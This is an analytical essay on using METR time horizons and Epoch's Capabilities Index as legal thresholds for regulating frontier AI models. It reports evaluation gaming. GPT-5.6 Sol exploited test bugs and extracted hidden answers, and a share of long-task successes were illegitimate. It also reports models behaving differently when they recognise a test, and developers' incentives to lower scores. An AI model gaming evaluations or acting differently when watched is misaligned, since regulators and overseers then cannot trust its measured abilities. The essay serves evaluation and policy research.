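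Benchmark results therefore can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public index, Epoch uses those two models as anchors, fixing their scores at 130 and 150 respectively.

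The anchors define the unit a statute would use. One point is a twentieth of the capability gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so a threshold of 170 would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The statute would have to specify the exact versions of both anchors. In October 2024, Anthropic released a second model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 134.3. If Epoch used that version as the lower anchor and kept the anchor's value at 130, each point would represent a smaller gain. A threshold of 170 would then cover models that now score as low as 165.7. At the recent rate of progress, the law would apply to frontier models about four months earlier, without a vote by the legislature. Epoch says it may revisit the anchors as it adds models and benchmarks.

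Epoch describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The logistic curve makes these steps equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, for example, any 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Epoch does not suggest that equal gains in ECI produce equal gains in anything else, such as economic value.

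A lawmaker could explain a score by converting it back into benchmark results. GPT-5, at 150, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, scored 7% and 1%. The lawmaker could also convert the score into METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted this relationship on about 60% of the models that had both a capability score and a time horizon, then tested it on the rest, where capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

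### The Bayesian version

Ho and colleagues chose the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores. Epoch AI announced a Bayesian version of the index on 4 November 2026, according to *Our latest work*. The formula is the same, but Epoch now estimates a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark.

Epoch calculates the ECI from benchmark scores alone, without using a model's release date, developer or training compute. Some scores come from Epoch's own tests and others from independent leaderboards or the developers' reports. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after Epoch has adjusted them to a common range. All of a qualifying model's scores count, including those near 0% or 100%.

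Under this rule, if a new model scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark, Epoch couldn't give it an ECI until someone had tested it on harder ones. Until then, a law that relied on the ECI alone would have no score for a model that was probably far above the legal threshold.

Epoch leaves missing results blank instead of counting them as zeros or estimating them, so a model with few results gets a less certain score but not automatically a lower one. This works well if the gaps are unrelated to how the model would have performed, but not if a developer publishes only its best results. Epoch's own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this problem because their results appear whether the model did well or badly.

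Real scores scatter around the ones that the formula predicts, and more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch therefore estimates a noise level σ for each benchmark. It assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with this standard deviation:

standard deviation = 2σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score. With a σ of 0.1, the typical error is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50% and 6 points when it is 90%. Less noisy benchmarks have more influence on a model's ECI.

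A Bayesian calculation begins with priors, which describe how plausible each value is before considering the data. Epoch's priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a very wide range, so the benchmark scores largely determine the result. For slopes and noise levels, Epoch assumes that benchmarks are similar to some degree and estimates how similar from the data. A benchmark with few results therefore gets a fairly typical slope unless its scores clearly support a different one.

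Epoch then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, favouring those that fit the scores and the priors. It rescales each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model's published ECI is the average of its rescaled capability across all the draws. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws, so if Epoch's assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance that the interval contains the model's capability. The interval does not account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong, for instance because a developer trained its model to do well on particular benchmarks.

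The anchors have no interval because their scores are the same in every draw. Epoch is still uncertain about how far apart the two models are, and this uncertainty is reflected in the intervals of all the other models. It matters most for models far from both anchors, which include the ones a new law would likely target.

### Scores at the frontier

In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores. The following figures are from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September, before either model appeared. The figures' intervals come from the earlier method, a bootstrap like METR's, with 500 repetitions.

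| Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
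| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | none (anchor) |

GPT-5.1 is close to an anchor and its interval is 2.3 points wide. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide.

If a law set its threshold at 160, the four strongest models in the table would all have estimates above it but intervals that extend below it. Treating each interval as a bell curve gives Claude Fable 5 about a 90% chance of exceeding the threshold, and GPT-5.6 Sol a little over 70%. The Bayesian version makes these probabilities easy to calculate, because Epoch can count the draws in which a model exceeds 160. Epoch can also count the draws in which one model scores higher than another, which is more reliable than checking whether their intervals overlap. A legislature would still have to decide how sure a regulator must be that a model exceeds the threshold.

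These margins look small next to METR's. Since reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) arrived in September 2024, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. At that rate, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 153.3 to 156.6, represents less than three months of progress. METR's range for the same model, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months at one doubling every 131 days. The difference is partly because METR uses 95% ranges, which are wider, and because Claude Opus 4.6 is fairly close to the GPT-5 anchor. Even so, the ECI is probably more precise than METR's measure for a law that needs to place a model relative to its rivals.

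At this pace, a fixed threshold would soon cover many models. Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

### Whether capability is one quantity

The formula gives each model a single capability value, which assumes that a model that is better at maths is also better at everything else. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true. They chose the formula because it was the simplest one to try, and they wanted to see whether it gave useful results.

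The formula predicts scores fairly well. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths, and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

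Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of different ages. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because older children have more of both, but the correlation nearly disappears within a single school class. A legal threshold near the frontier would mostly require comparing models released within months of each other, and the evidence for a single capability is weaker among such models.

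Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what a single capability score leaves out. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second combination uncorrelated with the first. The first combination accounted for about half the variation. The benchmarks that contributed most to this combination all had positive weights of similar size, as one would expect if it measured general capability.

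The second combination was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with random data. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to the video benchmark VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this combination were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest.

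The method required complete data, so Epoch filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. This could have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern without filling any gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its capability score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images.

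A single number may work as well as it does because models have one underlying ability, and improving it helps with everything. Alternatively, models may have many separate abilities that rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths. If the second explanation is right, the ECI is a good guide only while developers keep building all-round models. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores.

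In September 2026 a group outside Epoch published a version of the index with four capabilities per model, partly to put people on the same scale. No single ranking can reproduce both people's results and models' results. Most people get nearly every abstract puzzle right but do no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models tend to show the opposite pattern, and the best has scored 95% on those questions.

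The four capabilities that emerged were abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, working through long tasks, and answering older kinds of test question. When the researchers held back individual scores and predicted them from the rest, the four-capability version beat the single-capability one by about 1,000 points (margin of error 33) on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. Some of that improvement probably comes from the human test-takers, whose strengths differ from the models' far more than the models' strengths differ from one another.

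The four-capability version was also much less stable. The researchers had results for only 6% of the pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of capabilities. To get consistent answers, they had to add assumptions, for example that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. One of the capabilities covered older kinds of test question. Nobody had run the most relevant benchmarks for it on any frontier model, so the current models' scores on it came mostly from the assumptions.

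A statute with four capability scores would need four thresholds, or a rule for combining the scores into one number. That rule would be another single index, with weights that legislators or officials chose. A score that assumes new models are better than old ones would also be hard to defend in court. The single scale is the better choice for now for a law that only selects models for closer scrutiny, because it needs fewer assumptions and places most general-purpose models roughly correctly.

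Epoch also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, which could help a regulator find specialised models that the general score misses. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. To get a subject score, a model generally needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that subject. Results on two benchmarks are weak evidence for imposing a legal duty, but they are enough to help a regulator decide which models to examine.

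## Comparing models across generations as tests change and run out

A benchmark is no longer useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so a law that named a single benchmark would soon need amending. The time horizon and the ECI should last longer because METR can write longer tasks and still report hours, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks and still report points. But a legislature also needs a model to keep roughly the same score when the tests change. METR and Epoch have both already changed their tests and calculations, which provides some evidence of how far scores move.

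### New tasks, same models

METR's move from version 1.0 of its task set to version 1.1 changed more than the total of 228 tasks suggests. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the definition or human time of another 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks on which models could easily cheat. METR also switched to different software for running the tests. It then re-estimated the horizons of some older models, and it lists both figures for seven of them:

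| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models hadn't changed, but under a law with a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold in December 2025 and above it in February 2026. Most of the new figures are within the old margins of error, though the figure for the later GPT-4 is just below its old range of 4 to 16 minutes.

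The seven models ranked in the same order on the old and new tasks, but the ratios between their horizons changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. This weakens the case for setting a threshold at a multiple of a named model's horizon. That method cancels an error only if it changes both models' horizons by the same factor, and here the weak models' horizons fell while the strong models' rose. The method works better for models of similar strength. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times.

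METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". That is a reasonable choice for a research organisation, but a company newly subject to a law because of the change might well disagree.

The new tasks also shortened the measured doubling time for models released since 2024, from 109 days to 89. A rule that applied only when horizons doubled in under 100 days would have taken effect because of the new tasks. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times change the doubling time by less than 10%, but that finding doesn't cover a change of tasks.

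METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had version 1.0 horizons, because some of the others were no longer publicly available and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed a substantially different scaffold. Its trend line back to 2019 therefore combines old figures for the earliest models with new figures for the rest. Even if a statute defines a new scale carefully, testers can't measure a withdrawn model on it.

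### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the test

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours. Thresholds of 8, 24 and 40 hours all lie inside that range, so the estimate did not establish whether the model exceeded any of them.

METR corrected its calculation on 3 March by removing the unintended penalty on steep curves. The estimate fell to just under 12 hours and its range to 5.3–66 hours, which still includes all three thresholds. The penalty had generally raised the estimated horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so the correction narrowed the gap between them.

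The choice of tasks made an even larger difference. About 15% of the tasks are public, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would have put it below an eight-hour threshold.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on two problems, one that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed and another that it had solved 25% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks. According to the note, the scores are probably legitimate and show how much a few tasks can affect a time horizon.

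The range is so wide because METR has few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 fails, and finding where the success curve crosses one half takes failures as well as successes. Of 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and never solved the other five, according to Cotra. METR bases its margin of error on random draws of the tasks. If a draw leaves out most of those five, the curve may not cross one half until far beyond the longest task. If a draw includes several of them more than once, the curve crosses much earlier.

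This also makes the range lopsided. Its upper end is 5.5 times the corrected estimate, while its lower end is a little under half of that estimate. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour upper end comes from extending the curve past the data.

The range doesn't account for errors in the human times, which are mostly estimates for tasks this long. If METR lists a task at 20 hours but an expert would need only seven, a model that solves it gets credit for a much longer task than it completed. METR tested the effect of such overestimates by counting every task over eight hours as exactly eight. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10% to 15%, so inflated estimates alone can't explain the long horizons.

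Adding long tasks to a test can narrow the range around a model's estimated time horizon, but the range may be wide again for the next model. In January 2026, version 1.1 of METR's test lowered the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Three weeks later, METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the upper end was nearly seven times the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) attributes the problem to the original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less.

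A LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, argues that such wide ranges prevent METR's test from distinguishing models that are plainly different. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, whose range overlaps with that of GPT-4, released 15 months earlier. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models take the same tasks. A draw of unusually easy tasks raises both horizons, so the models' order is more certain than either horizon. The objection is stronger against a threshold in hours, because METR then has to estimate one model's horizon without comparing it with another's.

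METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, together with an estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The update with longer tasks came out on 20 November. For more than six months, a regulator with a 24-hour threshold would have had no reliable way to measure whether a model had reached it, while the best models' horizons probably more than tripled.

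METR could still judge new models in other ways. In September it examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and its summary of the evaluation called the model "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results (METR, 2026). The judgement rested mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. Such evidence could help a regulator decide which model to examine, but it does not provide a number of hours to compare with a threshold.

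### The longer tasks of November 2026

The November update, TH2, extends the measurement to much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Thresholds of 24 and 40 hours fall within TH2's range of task lengths.

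The new doubling time is close to the earlier figure of about four months, although METR had changed the tasks. This supports the claim that the time horizon can outlast its tests, at least as a measure of the pace of progress. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons*, had predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The November results show no such slowdown, which counts against the forecast, though the period it covers has another year left.

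METR will have to keep writing longer tasks, and timing people on them is expensive. Nguyen and Fithian put the usual number of attempts at about four per task. At that rate, thirty 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of expert work, nearly twice the 2,529 hours behind METR's entire original human baseline. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, tasks of the same relative difficulty will soon take 80 hours each and require double the expert hours. METR could rely on estimates instead, but a court would have to accept a threshold hardly tested against real people.

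Hours of one person's work may stop making sense as a unit once tasks get long enough. METR requires each task to be a single piece of work, and Cotra doubts that many tasks lasting months meet that condition. One person has to fix a simple bug because each step depends on the last, but a team can split up a month of programming and may do it better that way. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Its horizon might then jump from 80 hours to thousands without much change in the model. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully happen, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring how long a whole team would need instead, which would keep the unit in hours but change what those hours mean.

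In the title of their update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". This is partly because a program can't score open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks that call for judgement, and that models did worse on those than on coding. A time horizon based on automatically scored tasks can therefore keep doubling while other abilities improve at a different pace.

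Kinniment and colleagues also present a second index, the MCI, which they model separately from the time horizon. A second index is useful because models can be ranked without relying on human times, as Nguyen and Fithian showed with the older tasks by estimating each model's ability without first converting it into hours. A regulator could have more confidence in a ranking if it were the same on both measures, and would have a reason to look at how METR had calculated each one if the rankings differed. An index is less suitable as a threshold by itself because its points lack the plain meaning that made METR's hours attractive to legislators.

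### Adding benchmarks to the ECI

Epoch doesn't time people, so it avoids the cost of baselines, but its index also depends on a steady supply of harder tests. The ECI has grown from 39 benchmarks to 41 and then to more than 50. Epoch has begun to use each model's best result on each benchmark, which can raise the score of a model with several results on a benchmark but not that of a model with only one.

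New data can change the scores of old models because Epoch estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. Suppose an old model scored 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and an estimated difficulty of 140, which gives the model a capability score of 130. Several newer models then take the benchmark and do worse than their other results would predict. Epoch's calculation raises the benchmark's difficulty to 143, and the old model's capability score rises to 133, although nobody has tested it again. The score of a model with results on many benchmarks would change less, because it would also depend on those other results.

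The anchors limit this movement for models close to them, but they can increase it for models further away. If new results showed that the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 was 10% larger than Epoch had thought, each point would stand for a larger gain, and Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 in the September data, would drop to about 161.4. That drop equals about a month of frontier progress, which is small compared with the changes in METR's figures, but it would put the model below a threshold of 162.

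As with METR's tasks, scores on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered are poor evidence of which model is better. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an increase from 50% to 51% represents 0.4 points of capability, and one from 97% to 98% represents 4.2, so one lucky answer in a hundred matters about ten times as much near the top. A few faulty questions could hide the difference between two strong models. Epoch's statistical model gives results near the top little weight, which keeps the index from swinging sharply, but the margin of error grows until harder benchmarks arrive.

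Harder benchmarks are useful only if Epoch can link them to the old ones. If testers gave a new benchmark only to next year's models, the results would show which of those models was best, but not how far they were above GPT-5. The best links are models of intermediate age, which score well above zero on the new benchmark and well below the maximum on the old ones. Testers have to run these models before developers withdraw them. Only five model versions have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and a gap like that is hard to fill years later.

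METR doesn't need such links because it places each new task on its scale by how long the task takes humans. If those times are wrong, though, METR has no chain of overlapping results to correct them. The two methods are likely to fail for different reasons, so it is useful to compare their results.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Even if the same model always got the same score, a fixed capability threshold could soon go out of date because more and more models would pass it. A fixed poverty line has a similar problem, except that it covers fewer people over time. A government can measure incomes accurately for 50 years, but if it never raises the line, hardly anyone in a growing economy will still count as poor.

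The time until the best model reaches a time-horizon threshold is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. A threshold at eight times today's best horizon is three doublings away, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the best model would reach it in about 11 months. The table assumes a best horizon of 40 hours today and compares the current pace with METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months.

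| Threshold as a multiple of today's best | Length of task | Time to reach it at 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 hours | 4 months | 7 months |
| 8 | 320 hours | 11 months | 21 months |
| 32 | 1,280 hours | 18 months | 35 months |
| 100 | 4,000 hours | 24 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 | 40,000 hours | 36 months | 70 months |

A bill with a threshold at eight times today's best time horizon could be out of date before it took effect. Raising the threshold to 1,000 times would delay that by only about two years at the current pace. It would also require measuring models on tasks of 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years for one person, and no such measurement exists.

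The result is similar for the ECI. If the best score keeps rising at the recent rate of about 14 points a year, a model would cross a threshold 15 points above today's best in about 13 months. That threshold is roughly as far away as the eightfold one, since each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to five points.

Legislators can't rely on forecasts to set a threshold that will still make sense years later. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The reports in November put the best models at about a working week. The first forecast was too low and the second now looks too high, although METR changed its tasks in between.

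A fixed threshold may still be right if it marks a particular danger. If models with a certain score can help someone commit a serious crime, they remain dangerous after better models appear, so the law should cover more models each year, including small and cheap ones. That growth would be a nuisance in a law meant only to select the few most advanced models for closer scrutiny. Such a law would need regular updates, like the yearly review in SB 53, though more than three doublings would pass even between yearly changes.

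### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold avoids this problem by comparing models with the best ones available, as the EU does in its definition of high-impact capabilities. For example, a law could cover every model within five ECI points of the highest score, or every model with at least half the longest measured horizon. Testers would mostly have to compare models of similar age on the same tests. Both measures are more reliable for such comparisons than for placing models on a scale meant to last for years.

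Models don't stay near the frontier for long. At current rates, a model that set a new record would stay within five ECI points of the best model for about four months, and would have at least half the longest time horizon of any model for 3.6 months. This could be long enough for a review at release, but duties such as reporting incidents or protecting a model's parameters make sense for as long as people use the model. The law could keep covering a model once it has qualified.

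A relative threshold would also make a developer's duties depend on its rivals. In Epoch's September data, the highest score was 162.5, so a rule covering models within five points of the top score would have applied from 157.5 upwards. Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 157.3, would have missed the threshold by 0.2 points, far less than the margin of error. If another company had then released a model with a score of 167, the threshold would have risen to 162. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen below it, although none of them had changed. Developers couldn't know in advance whether a planned model would qualify.

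The rule also depends on finding the best model, because the threshold will be too low if testers miss it. METR warns that its published horizons aren't a complete record of the most capable models, and its mid-2026 list lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

A relative threshold always covers someone, even if progress stops and the best models turn out to be harmless. It leaves out models well behind the leader, even if they become dangerous. It can't limit progress, because it rises whenever a stronger model appears.

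Some of these difficulties disappear if the law uses a fixed reference model, as SB 1047 once did by referring to the performance of a large 2024 model. Rivals' releases then wouldn't affect the threshold. But the best models would pass a fixed reference as quickly as they would a fixed number, and the changes in GPT-4's horizon show how unreliable a distant reference can be. The reference should be close in ability to the models the law targets. It should also be an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so that testers can still run it after the developer stops offering it.

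A threshold can also be based on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. It is met when overall capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation of that research plausibly explains the increase. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra considered the policy alongside METR's investigation of the company and concluded that Anthropic probably already had. Such a threshold doesn't go out of date as models improve, but people have to agree on the earlier rate, the current rate and the cause of the difference. METR's figure for the pace since 2024 changed by about a fifth when METR replaced some of its tasks.

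## How scoring choices and incentives can move a result

In June 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR ran the model on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and got three very different horizons from the same attempts. Sol cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating. METR (2026) published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
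|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests METR used for grading. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

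All three rules have defects. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper end of the range rose to more than five years of full-time work.

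A law with a 24-hour threshold would have exempted Sol under the first rule and covered it under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while either of the other figures would put it far ahead of both. METR concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The 270-hour figure is therefore probably the most misleading of the three.

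Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. gentic.news reports a horizon of 5.7 hours for the earlier GPT-5.4 under METR's usual rule, and about 13 hours if manipulated runs count as successes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR found in the spring of 2026 that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. A threshold of a day or more would depend heavily on results from those tasks, and therefore on how carefully someone had checked the runs. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide how to score them. Another laboratory could follow the same written rule and decide some cases differently.

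The definition of success affects a model's score even when the model makes an honest attempt. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks behind the ECI, counts a software repair as successful if it passes automated tests. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed.

### Settings a law would have to fix

A score also depends on elicitation, and the size of the effect varies widely between settings. The scaffold seems to matter less than many people expect. *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon in 14.5%. Neither difference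 was statistically significant.

The same note reports a test of a larger budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. This is reassuring only for budgets that are already generous. METR's (2026) survey of ways to measure ability quotes the UK AI Security Institute, which used a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a time horizon.

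Repeated attempts can have a much larger effect. The survey cites results for AlphaCode, an older programming system, which solved close to 0% of problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer also raises scores on GSM8K.

METR averages a model's six attempts at each task. If a law counted the best attempt instead, the time horizons would be longer. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, GPT-5 succeeded in about half of its attempts but solved about two-thirds of the tasks at least once.

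Developers also sell different settings of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol has an "ultra mode" that divides work among several copies of the model, and R&D World reports that it scored 91.9 on one benchmark in this mode. Since Epoch uses a model's best result on each benchmark, a regulator who tested only the standard mode might not reproduce the published ECI.

A statute or regulation would therefore have to specify:

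- the version of the model, and whether its safeguards are on
- the scaffold and tools
- the reasoning setting and the budget
- the number of attempts, and how to combine them
- the treatment of cheating

On the evidence so far, the budget and the rule for combining attempts deserve more care than the choice between two competent scaffolds. A fixed budget is easy to reproduce, but METR's survey gives some reason to think that new models gain most at high budgets, so a budget that was generous when the law passed could understate what later models can do. The alternative, raising the budget until the score stops rising, comes closer to measuring a model's full ability, but some scores have kept rising up to the largest budgets tried.

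Even when the settings are written down, a developer and a regulator may get different results because the developer knows the model better. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's statements about training and elicitation. A regulator without this help would probably get a lower score. Software faults can also lower a score. In the scaffold comparison, METR's scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and a researcher had to find and rescore them.

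### When a low score is worth money

If a score above 160 brought audits and penalties, a company with a model at 161 would have a reason to put less effort into elicitation than it does when it wants a high score to advertise. Without falsifying anything, it could test at a modest reasoning setting, leave a faulty prompt unrepaired, or accept METR's usual treatment of cheating and do nothing to stop its model from cheating. Nobody has yet observed how developers respond to such a trigger, but the means of lowering or raising a score already exist.

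*Training on test material* usually raises a score, and a few tasks can be enough. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four. Those failures lowered its estimated horizon to 59 minutes. Training on a few of the longer tasks could have lengthened the horizon without making the model better at anything else. A legal threshold would discourage this kind of training, because a higher score would bring legal duties. But the same knowledge of the test would help a company that wanted its model to score low.

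*Selective reporting* is easier when the evaluator depends on the developer for data. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Reporting so many scores leaves less room for choosing favourable ones, but METR had only ten business days of access and ran few tests itself. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved it. OpenAI had the legal right to block parts of the Sol summary, although METR says the company's review changed none of METR's conclusions. METR warns readers not to treat the Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight.

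*Withholding a model* avoids the test altogether. METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public, and Epoch's independent sources can't run a model they have no access to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests have often come just before release, long after a company's own staff began using the model. Metavert relays METR's estimate that in February and March 2026 the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours, while the best internal ones were probably at 16 hours or more. A law that applied only after a public test would not have covered the stronger models. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

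A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which examine how a model behaves rather than what it can do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws on Anthropic's published audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judging model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for estimating neither the size nor the direction of the effect.

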